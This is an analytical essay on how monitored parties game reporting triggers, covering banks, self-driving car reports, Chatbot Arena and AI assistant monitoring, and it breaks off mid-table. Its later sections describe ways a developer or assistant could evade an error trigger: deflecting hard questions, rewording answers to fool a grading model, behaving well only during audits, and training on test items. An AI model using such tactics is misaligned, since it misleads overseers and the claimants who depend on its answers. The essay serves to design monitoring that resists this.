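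If daily results follow a bell curve, that many extra exceptions imply that the estimate is about 18% too low. Begley and colleagues put the figure at roughly 20%. The banks' average capital charge for trading risk in 2008 was $1.67 billion, so an understatement of that size would reduce the average bank's required capital by more than $300 million.

The effect was also larger where banks had more to gain. It was concentrated in banks with big trading businesses, and it was almost twice as strong after a bank's share price fell by at least 5%, when raising new capital is harder. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Reported risk responded less to past market volatility when equity was low, which suggests banks chose milder assumptions about volatility.

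Poor models could explain some of this without any gaming, because a bank with a poor model may lose money, run short of equity and keep having exceptions. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at the boundary between the green and amber zones. A green bank has a strong reason to avoid a fifth exception, which brings closer supervision and a higher capital multiplier. A bank already in amber has less reason to avoid another exception because it already faces both. They compared banks with up to three exceptions in the past three quarters, which could expect to stay green, with banks that had four to eight. The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter and the second averaged 2.38.

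That comparison is weaker than it looks. Four to eight exceptions in three quarters is 1.3 to 2.7 per quarter, so a bank whose model was simply bad, and stayed bad, would do about as poorly as the second group did. The second group also has only 24 observations. A related result is more convincing: low equity went with a larger increase in exceptions above the boundary than below it, and the difference grew when the researchers looked only at banks close to the boundary. A bad model doesn't explain why a shortage of capital should matter more on one side. (In the full sample, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.)

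The boundary may also explain why exceptions were so rare in calm years, when banks averaged 0.09 per quarter, a seventh of what a sound model would produce. A bank that wants to stay in the green zone has a reason to overstate its risk a little, so knowing the threshold may have made comfortable banks too cautious. It may also have led strained banks to be less cautious than they should have been.

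### The same borrower under two rules

Exceptions show that a bank's estimate was wrong, but not what the bank would have reported if nothing had depended on the estimate. A rule change in Germany comes close to showing that.

From 2007, banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to determine how much capital they needed for a loan. Only the largest banks chose to do this, and the supervisor had to approve their models one loan portfolio at a time. For some years, therefore, a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others.

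Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's loan records to find firms that had borrowed from two banks, one whose capital requirement for the loan depended on its own estimate of default risk and one whose requirement did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year, but the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a firm with the median default probability of 0.38%, that means reporting about 0.27% to 0.30%, which cuts the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

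The lower estimates understated actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, the required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. Estimates that had no effect on capital did not show the same bias. The understatement was greatest for the safest borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. It was also greater at banks that were short of capital, and under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

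This is stronger causal evidence than the study of trading risk, because the comparison holds the firm and the year constant, and further tests also allow for differences between banks. However, portfolios didn't move to the new rule in random order. Supervisors waited until they trusted a model before approving it, which should have made the approved estimates better than the others, but they were worse.

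The evidence on intent is mixed. The banks charged interest rates on these loans that were at least as high as on the others, so they seem to have known how risky the borrowers were when they lent the money. But they did not lower the estimate for an existing borrower when the new rule began to apply to that loan. In 2010, estimates for new loans, made in the year after the reform, fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it.

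Nobody, then, seems to have gone through the old files lowering the numbers. Behn and colleagues liken the outcome to Goodhart's law, because the reform changed the banks' incentives, which made their models less accurate. One way this can happen is through information that can't be verified using the model. A loan officer who hears that a firm is about to lose its biggest customer has less reason to record it once a worse rating means the bank must hold more capital, so the bank's risk estimates can become too low without anyone deciding to misreport them.

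Banks can also inflate the capital side of the ratio. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a capital exercise that the European Banking Authority ran in 2011. Banks substantially increased their reported capital by reducing regulatory deductions, without a matching increase in their owners' funds or a reduction in risk. The size of the effect varied greatly between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated the practice.

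### Goeasy's write-offs

A single lender's accounts are much harder to interpret than data on many banks. On 10 March 2026, the Canadian company goeasy, which lends to consumers with weaker credit records, reported write-offs of C$331 million for the last quarter of 2025. Of this, C$178 million was unexpected, equal to nearly two-thirds of its 2024 profit. The company also raised its allowance for future losses by C$86 million. Its shares fell by as much as 60%.

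A write-off is the final step, when a lender stops counting money it no longer expects to recover. Under IFRS 9, the loss should already have reduced profit as the loans moved through the stages. In *Goeasy shows that it's still too easy to hide a credit loss* (2026), an opinion column in IFR, the former banker Prasad Gollakota concludes that the write-offs look "less like a sudden deterioration than a late admission".

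He describes how a lender can delay recognising a loss without breaking the standard. Consumer borrowers often pay part of what they owe, get a deferral or have their loan extended, and the lender decides whether this means they have recovered. Suppose a borrower is 29 days late and the lender extends the loan. If the count of late days restarts at zero, the loan does not trigger the 30-day presumption, even though the borrower is no better able to pay.

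The published figures give him some support. If goeasy had already set aside enough for these loans, writing them off would have used up part of the allowance. Instead, the company had to increase it. This suggests that the earlier provisions were too small, but an honest forecast that proved too optimistic would have had the same result. The column does not include goeasy's explanation or any evidence that it used extensions in this way. An auditor could only settle the question with records for individual loans, showing what stage each was in a year before the write-off and how often the company had changed its terms. Without those records, the case remains disputed and is a poor basis for claims about gaming.

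### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report every disengagement. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, it meant switching the technology off to protect the occupants or the public.

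A company can report fewer disengagements per mile without making its car safer, though people could easily read these reports as a safety ranking. For example, a company drives 100,000 test miles. Its technology fails ten times and its drivers take over another 90 times as a precaution, so it reports one disengagement per 1,000 miles. If it tells its drivers to wait longer before taking over, the 90 precautions might fall to 20, and it would then report one per 3,333 miles. The car would be no better, and the tests would be more dangerous. The company could get a similar result by testing on easier roads.

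Even the definition left room for choice. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the definition in the Assembly's document is narrower. If a driver takes over because the car seems hesitant near a school, that might count under the broader definition but not the narrower one.

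The reports also left out most of the driving that affected the public. Companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows them to charge passengers. Waymo has such a permit and was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. The reports excluded tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation too. When the DMV released the figures for the year to November 2025, it stated in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

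Companies objected to the measure for a different reason. In the comments that the DMV summarises, stakeholders complained that it made them report large numbers of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and dropped them in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. That decision shows that the measure was poor, but it isn't evidence that any company told its drivers to wait. The reports couldn't have revealed such an instruction, because the companies themselves recorded when and why their drivers took over.

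The new rules replace the single count with several:

| Measure | What counts | Permits covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably and a test driver takes over | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
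| Distance | All vehicle miles travelled | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | Same format as federal crash reports | Testing and deployment |

Improving all of these at once is harder. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will have fewer crashes but more immobilisations. Outsiders can also check details in the immobilisation reports, such as how long the car stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

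Companies can still game two of the measures in obvious ways. The company judges whether a takeover followed a system failure or was only a precaution, so it keeps some of its old discretion. Developers also know the exact braking limit in advance, and a car that never brakes harder than 4.9 metres per second squared has no hard-braking events to report. At that rate, it needs 25 metres to stop from 35 mph, one metre more than at 5.1. Gentler braking might prevent some rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, but it would be worse for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

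### The 30-second rule

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports from self-driving companies since 2021. Its reporting order counts a crash if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. If the order counted only crashes where the automation was on at the moment of impact, a car could keep a crash from being counted by handing control to the driver just before hitting something.

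An automated driving system can shut down seconds before a crash without any attempt to hide the crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that the automated system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier. The software had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. A rule based only on the moment of impact would have attributed this crash to the human driver.

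To escape a 30-second window, a car would have to hand over control more than 30 seconds before the crash. At 65 mph it travels about 870 metres in that time, and no system can predict most crashes from that far away. The window also includes some crashes that are entirely the driver's fault, such as when someone takes over on a clear road and runs a red light 20 seconds later. This matters little for a reporting rule, because investigators can determine the cause afterwards, while a crash that nobody reports may never be investigated. The rule also doesn't require proof of intent, because it treats a deliberate handover and a software fault alike.

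NHTSA revised the order in June 2025, and California has aligned its own crash reports with the revised version. Companies there must keep reporting in the same format even if the federal government revokes its requirement. Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before the California Assembly's hearing in June 2026.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by a score calculated from visitors' votes. Developers know exactly how they will be judged, and a high rank attracts customers and press coverage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some developers had tested many versions in private before choosing one to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image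 tasks. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard.

This is the problem of choosing the luckiest of several updates, on a larger scale. Singh and colleagues demonstrated it by submitting the same model twice without telling the operator. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operator, now called Arena, replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. This is correct, because each margin was about 21 points, which makes the margin for the 17-point difference about 30. But a developer who publishes only the better score exploits this random variation. If 27 equally good variants each have a margin of 21 points, the best will score about 21 points too high on average.

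Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible, because the gain from luck shrinks as votes accumulate, halving when the number of votes quadruples. Arena also objects to a simulation in the study that produces much larger gains, which the paper gives as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena says the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. The smaller estimates are more credible.

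Variants can also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. Arena argues that choosing the better version is legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find the model that people prefer. This argument holds only if the developer releases the version that got the score.

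Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters, rather than the publicly available one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version for comparison. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark is the most direct evidence of intent in any of these cases, but it is one person's account and doesn't establish who made the decision.

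A developer can also train a model on the kind of questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that another language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure how human voters would react. It still shows that a model can improve on one kind of test without getting much better overall. Access to the data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third.

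Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since eight of the study's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues call the policy undisclosed, while Arena says that it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use them. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The policy that LMArena (2025), as the operator was then called, published that September still lets developers test multiple variants and withdraw them. But if a model collected its votes before release, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck, because the developer can't choose which of them to keep. They don't correct for training a model to please voters,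 because the new voters have much the same tastes.

### Inconsistent reports from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report each decision to remove or restrict content, with the reasons for it. Platforms must send these reports without undue delay to a European Commission database (*Automated Transparency*, 2024). This record is far more detailed than any that AI developers publish about their monitoring. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo and colleagues, 2023) analysed all 353 million reports that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports.

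A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies on the platform X. Platforms also followed the database's structure only in part. These problems could be gaming, but the researchers also found that the structure did not fully suit what platforms had to report. Companies fitting millions of decisions a day into unfamiliar categories would make many honest mistakes. Burnat and Davidson, who based some of their simulation's assumptions on this audit, also note that the audit does not identify intent.

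A better test would examine the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes should make a platform look worse about as often as better, unless the form biases them in one direction. If the errors mostly made the platform look better, and did so more in the months before an audit, gaming would be a more plausible explanation. Researchers could run this kind of test in the bank studies because they knew which banks gained most from a low estimate.

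### Monitoring triggers for AI

None of these cases documents a developer or deployer gaming a monitoring trigger. Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena affected a ranking but did not require anyone to act. The disengagement reports came from test cars and had no threshold at which the DMV had to intervene, so a favourable count helped a company's reputation but did not spare it any penalty.

The closest case among deployed systems is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California Assembly, the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. If the claims are true, Cruise hid evidence about a single event from a regulator, which is misconduct in a reporting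 system for deployed AI but doesn't involve a threshold or error rate.

Gaming would be hard to document even if it were common. An outsider would need the written rule, the developer's reports and an independent estimate of the true error rate over the same period. The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to publish even the written rule. Banks must disclose far more, and Begley and colleagues still needed 12 years of filings to find the pattern.

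The banking evidence gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in AI. In both studies, the bank produced the estimate itself, a lower estimate immediately saved it money, and any penalty was distant and uncertain. A developer is in much the same position if it measures its own assistant's error rate and loses an update when the rate is too high. The size of the effect in AI is unknown. Nobody has randomly varied such a developer's incentives, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the banks' figure of roughly 20% reflects how much capital costs a bank, which has no direct counterpart in an AI contract.

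## Whether publishing the criteria invites manipulation

The banks in both studies knew the rule they had to satisfy, which might suggest that an agency should keep the criteria of its own trigger secret. The studies can't settle that, because they compare banks with more and less to gain under a known rule, and none of the banks faced a secret one. The case for secrecy depends instead on an argument with four premises:

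1. The developer knows the rule.
2. An alarm would cost it money or reputation.
3. It can change the record more cheaply than the system.
4. Nobody is likely to notice.

If all four premises hold, the developer has good reason to game the trigger. Publishing the criteria makes the first premise true, which makes gaming more likely. But each premise has exceptions.

### When the argument fails

Even if nobody publishes the rule, a developer may have written it or be able to work out the limit from past decisions. If the agency withdraws an update on a day with 23 errors but not on a day with 19, only four limits are possible (20 to 23). Schools do something similar with exams. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), a study of American state tests, found that students did better on questions about skills that made up a larger share of earlier tests, probably because teachers had concentrated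 on what they expected to come up again. A rule stays secret longer when the tester makes few decisions or keeps changing the test.

The developer also has little reason to prevent an alarm that leads only to a second sample of answers. However, a company may care about a figure even when the rule attaches no penalty to it, as with California's disengagement reports. And a trigger without consequences for the developer gives it no reason to improve the assistant either.

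The premise that changing the record is easier than fixing the fault doesn't always hold, but it is most likely to hold when the fault is difficult to fix. Correcting the savings limit might take an afternoon. Getting disability questions right might take months, whereas adding one sentence to the system prompt would make the assistant turn them away.

Publishing the criteria makes gaming easier, because the developer knows what to change, but it can also make detection more likely. If the agency publishes its definition of a wrong answer along with the monthly error rate, a claimants' organisation can put its own questions to the assistant and compare the results with the published rate.

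Suppose a fault would cost €30,000 to fix, an alarm would cost the developer €50,000, and the penalty for gaming is €100,000. The expected cost of gaming is:

cost of gaming = cost of changing the record + chance of detection × penalty

| Situation | Changing the record | Chance of detection | Cost of gaming | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret rule, easy to guess | €15,000 | 10% | €25,000 | Game |
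| Secret rule, hard to guess | €25,000 | 10% | €35,000 | Fix |
| Published rule, only the agency checks | €2,000 | 10% | €12,000 | Game |
| Published rule, outsiders check too | €2,000 | 30% | €32,000 | Fix |

The amounts are invented, but they show that publication can help or do harm. It does harm if the developer could not have guessed the rule and no outsider is able or willing to check, and it helps if the developer could have guessed the rule anyway and outsiders start checking.

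### What there is to publish

The criteria of a trigger have several parts, and an agency can publish some of them and keep others to itself.

| Part | What a developer can do if it knows this in advance | What hiding it costs an honest developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Turn hard questions away to reduce the count | It doesn't know what to improve |
| Threshold | Let quality slip to just below the limit | It can't tell whether an update is good enough |
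| Test cases | Train on those questions | Very little |
| Schedule | Behave well only while somebody is checking | Less time to prepare for an audit |
| Results | Work out a secret threshold over time | It can't find and fix the fault |

Hiding the threshold changes how far a developer goes to game the trigger, but it doesn't prevent gaming. Suppose the developer knows that the alarm goes off at 20 errors a day. If the assistant makes 25, the developer knows it has to remove six from the count, and if the assistant makes 12, the developer knows it can ignore them. A secret threshold takes away that knowledge. But making the assistant turn away hard questions lowers the count whatever the threshold is, so a dishonest developer can still do that, and may turn away more questions to be safe. An honest developer may hold back a useful update that raises errors from 10 to 14 because it can't tell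 whether 14 is acceptable.

Hiding the test cases stops the developer from training on a fixed list of questions. If the agency draws new questions each day from what claimants ask, the developer can only answer more of them correctly by making the assistant better at that kind of question. An honest developer loses almost nothing when the questions are hidden, because it still knows what counts as a wrong answer. However, hiding the questions doesn't prevent evasive answers, because an assistant can decline to answer a question it has never seen.

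Audit dates, like test cases, are of little use to an honest developer. A private audit schedule exposed the misreporting company in every run of Burnat and Davidson's simulation.

Publishing results is different from publishing criteria because results come after the test. For banks, publishing results can do damage unrelated to gaming. *Stress tests and information disclosure* models a regulator that knows which banks could survive a future shock. If the regulator discloses nothing in a crisis, the market may break down because nobody trusts any bank. If it discloses too much, banks can no longer share risks with each other, just as nobody would insure a house known to be about to burn down. In that model, the regulator should publish nothing in normal times and part of what it knows in bad times. This problem has no obvious counterpart in the benefits assistant, whose users can only gain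 from knowing how often it is wrong.

### Lazear on announcing the test

Hiding the test cases has a drawback when the developer's incentives are weak. Edward Lazear (2006) compares exams with speed traps in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose a road is 100 miles long, ten police officers can each watch one mile, and the fine for speeding on a watched mile is $200. If drivers don't know where the officers are, the chance of a fine is 10% on every mile, so speeding costs an average of $20 a mile. If the police announce their positions, speeding costs $200 on each of the ten watched miles and nothing on the other 90.

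| Driver's gain from speeding | Positions secret | Positions announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 a mile | Speeds nowhere | Speeds on 90 miles |
| $30 a mile | Speeds on all 100 miles | Speeds on 90 miles |

Secrecy is much better when the gain is small, because the average fine of $20 deters the driver everywhere. When the gain is $30, secrecy deters nobody, while announcing the positions at least protects ten miles. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should announce exactly what they will test if students find learning hard, and keep the requirements broad if students learn easily.

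The agency could also announce something in between. Suppose the assistant covers ten benefit topics and the agency can check two each month. The developer pays €10,000 for each topic that fails the check, and keeping a topic accurate costs €3,000 a month.

- If the agency could check any of the ten, the expected penalty is 2/10 × €10,000 = €2,000 per topic, and the developer maintains none of them.
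- If it announces which two it will check, the developer maintains those two.
- If it announces six topics and secretly picks two of them, the expected penalty is 2/6 × €10,000 = €3,333, and the developer maintains all six.

A larger penalty would be better still. Above €15,000 per failed topic, the developer would maintain all ten without any announcement.

In this model, the monitored party can neglect whatever nobody watches, but it can't falsify anything. Drivers can choose whether to slow down, but they can't tamper with the radar. The result therefore applies to a developer that puts its best engineers on the tested topics, but is less useful against one that makes the assistant evasive.

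### Ederer, Holden and Meyer on hiding the weights

When a trigger has two measures, the agency can publish both and keep their weights secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine when this works. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. Their examples include the *U.S. News* law school ranking, which published its weights. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test score.

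In their model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks and knows which one is easier for it, while the principal (whoever pays the agent) doesn't. Suppose the agency pays the developer a bonus for accurate answers and for answers that claimants can use, and the developer has ten units of effort to spend. With a published rate of €500 per unit on both tasks, every split earns €5,000, so the developer puts all ten units into the easier task. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays €800 per unit and which pays €200:

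| Effort | First outcome | Second outcome | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 units on one task | €8,000 | €2,000 | €5,000 |
| 5 units on each | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |

The developer knows both measures, both possible payment rules and that a coin toss will determine which rule applies, but not the result of the toss. A developer that dislikes risk will therefore split its effort between the measures, which is what the agency wants.

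This form of secrecy is expensive because a developer that bears more risk will want more pay. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than any such gamble if any one of these conditions fails:

- The agent knows something about its own costs that the principal doesn't.
- It dislikes risk enough to put effort into both tasks.
- The principal cares enough about balance between the tasks.

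If all three hold, opacity can be better than every transparent contract, for example when the agent only slightly prefers one task. (The comparison covers only payment rules that are linear once the coin has landed.)

It is doubtful that the condition about risk holds for AI. A large developer with thousands of customers will hardly notice whether one agency pays it €8,000 or €2,000, so it can put all its effort into the easier task and rely on the average payment. The method is more likely to work for a small company that depends on a single contract.

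### Leitner and Williams on overcaution

Secrecy can also make honest parties too careful. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams study regulators that use secret models to test whether banks could survive a crisis. Revealing the model leads to gaming, but keeping it secret can discourage banks from making socially useful investments because they fear failing the test.

Suppose a bank could earn $10 million from a new kind of loan, but would lose $40 million if the regulator's model judged those loans too risky and the bank failed the test. If the bank thinks there is a 25% chance of failing, its expected result is:

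0.75 × $10 million − 0.25 × $40 million = −$2.5 million

If the regulator keeps the model secret, the bank won't make the loans, even though they would probably have passed. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes the loans whenever they pass, including when the model underestimates their risk.

The regulator can avoid this choice by making the test easier. If the chance of failing drops to 10%, the expected gain is $5 million, and the bank makes the loans without seeing the model. But an easier test also passes more banks that are short of capital. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example if capital shortfalls aren't very costly, because gaming then does less damage. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they add that secrecy is the wrong choice if the regulator can set the passing standard but is very unsure what the banks are like.

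The benefits assistant could become overcautious in the same way. If the developer doesn't know whether an answer that omits a deadline counts as wrong, its safest choice is to have the assistant send every difficult question to the local office. Secrecy about the measure would then cause the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The developer could ask the agency for a clearer definition, but the agency can't give one without disclosing part of the measure.

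### The case for publication

The most basic reason to publish a rule is fair notice. A company that loses an update or pays a penalty should have been able to find out beforehand what the agency expected. Notice also matters for safety, because a developer can only build an assistant to meet a standard it knows.

Publishing the criteria also makes figures comparable. Two agencies may both report an error rate of 3%, even though only one counts answers that omit a deadline. Anyone choosing between their assistants would need both definitions to see that the stricter agency's assistant is probably better.

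A published rule can also attract useful criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor could find the flaw in the first ChatGPT drift study because they knew which numbers it had tested. A trigger that forces companies to withdraw products deserves at least as much scrutiny as a research paper.

Finally, publication is a check on whoever enforces the rule. A service manager could raise a secret limit from 20 errors to 25 in the week before a minister's visit, or lower it to get rid of a developer that the agency dislikes. In a paper for a 2019 conference on bank stress tests, Guynn argues more broadly that central bank officials depend more on transparency for their legitimacy and independence than elected politicians do, because voters can't replace officials who hide too much.

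Some of these benefits are available without full publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies' confidential information and publish their conclusions. It argues that public transparency isn't enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor could criticise a secret rule and notice any changes to it, but the developer would still lack fair notice. The proposal faces the same tension, because it asks for audit procedures that are transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and for audit criteria that are safe from gaming. Publishing the method and hiding the test questions would satisfy both demands reasonably well.

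### When the developer sets its own trigger

Developers write their own monitoring plans under the EU AI Act, and AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so nobody can keep these rules secret from the party that might game them. Yet people in this debate often assume that somebody other than the developer writes the rule.

Leaving such a plan unpublished hides it from claimants, researchers and competitors, the people most likely to notice if the reported figures are wrong. This arrangement matches the published rule that only the agency checks, which is the easiest to game of those in the table above. The usual argument for secrecy therefore doesn't apply to these plans, although a company may have other reasons to withhold them, such as protecting its security measures.

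An outside group that draws its own sample of answers can keep the test cases secret, even if the developer wrote the rest of the rule.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The United States has recently had this debate about banks. Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in an imagined severe recession. The result determines each bank's stress capital buffer, which is extra capital on top of the minimum:

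buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

If a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets in the imagined recession, and its planned dividends come to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%.

The results of the Fed's stress tests were already public, and banks learned the scenario by 15 February each year, but they had only partial information about the models used to estimate losses under it. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this arrangement in a 2016 speech, quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). He said full disclosure would let banks "optimize portfolio characteristics based on the parameters of the model" and take risks that the test doesn't capture well. Banks complained that they could fail unexpectedly despite their best efforts. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Fed for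 more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

The Fed had announced changes that same month and issued the proposals in October 2025. Under *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025), the Fed would publish full documentation of the models every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the documentation would include equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions, known limitations and the alternatives the Fed considered.

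According to the Fed's proposal, publishing the stress test models would let banks understand how much capital each line of business requires, plan further ahead and lend more. Disclosure is the remedy for overcaution in Leitner and Williams's model. Fed governor Stephen Miran supported the proposal for a different reason. In American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, he says that the test "has not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide".

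Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicts that banks will buy riskier assets where the published models underestimate the risk, and adjust their balance sheets or buy temporary hedges to look safer during the test. Suppose a bank moves $10 billion from loans that would lose 5% in a recession, as the model predicts, to loans that would lose 7% when the model predicts only 4%. Its projected losses would fall by $100 million, but its actual losses in a recession would rise by $200 million.

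This is a harder problem than false reporting because it is legal. Supervisors can see from a bank's reports that it has bought these loans, but the bank hasn't broken a rule. Detection therefore doesn't deter it, and the fourth premise of the argument for secrecy hardly matters.

Barr also doubts that public comments will make the models more accurate. He expects banks to object to whatever raises their capital requirements and ignore whatever lowers them, so that revisions only push the requirements down. Suppose a model contains ten mistakes that cancel out, five that each make the buffer 0.1 points too high and five that each make it 0.1 points too low. If banks report only the mistakes that hurt them, and the Fed corrects all five, the buffer ends up half a point too low even though every correction was justified. Outside criticism is reliable only if somebody also has an interest in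 finding mistakes in the other direction. The benefits agency could ask claimants' organisations as well as the developer, but the Fed would find this harder because bank customers seldom study loss models.

Several of Barr's other objections apply to any published test:

- Annual consultation makes the models slower to change, so they fall behind new products and risks.
- Banks may rely on the Fed's model instead of their own risk management, and all buy the assets that it treats kindly.
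- The Fed can't take back the details once it has published them.

He adds that the proposal states that gaming will increase but doesn't estimate by how much. This is a serious gap because, without an estimate, nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the added gaming.

One of his predictions partly came true within months. In February 2026, the Fed kept the existing buffers until 2027 instead of updating them with that year's results. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as saying that waiting would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in its models after public feedback. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, replied that the tests were already stagnating and that the buffers were out of date. Both descriptions are fair, because collecting feedback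 takes time, and the buffers go out of date while the Fed waits for it.

On 30 September 2026, the Fed's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr again dissenting, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The final rules largely follow the proposals, and from 2028 the Fed will average the results of each bank's last two tests. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total.

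Barr would have preferred to separate capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then have less reason to game the test, but a bad result would also have no automatic consequence.

The vote did not settle whether publication increases gaming. No capital buffers will be based on the published models before 2027. Even then, a fall in capital requirements wouldn't by itself show gaming, because the Fed changed the models at the same time. Barr calculates that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this. Better evidence of gaming would be if tested banks shifted towards assets whose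 risks the published models underestimate and similar banks outside the test did not.

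## Designs that hold up when the rule is known

The Fed's vote didn't settle whether publishing criteria leads to more gaming. An agency can still limit the damage by choosing a rule that is hard to game even when developers know it. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, sample-size floors and escalating audits each stop one kind of misreporting. Neither helps if a developer can improve the figure the rule measures, and report it accurately, without helping anybody.

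### Giving equivalent answers the same score

Suppose a grading model scores how misleading the benefits assistant's answers are, from 0 to 1. The assistant tells a claimant who qualifies for housing support, "You do not qualify," and the grader scores the answer 0.9. If the assistant writes "Based on what you have told me, you may not qualify", the score is 0.2, although she will probably not apply in either case. The developer can therefore lower the score by changing the wording without correcting the mistake.

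Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, propose a remedy for platforms that recommend content. The auditor publishes groups of variants that mean the same thing, such as one video with several captions. Every variant then gets the highest score in its group, so swapping one for another within the group no longer changes the score. They call this the *semantic envelope*.

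The envelope also limits how much harmful content can pass an audit. Let α be the lowest envelope score of any harmful group. Each harmful item then adds at least α to the total, so

harmful share of what users see ≤ average envelope score ÷ α

In their main example, the catalogue has four harmless items and three harmful groups, each with an original and a disguised version:

| Harmful group | Original | Disguised | Envelope score for both |
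| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
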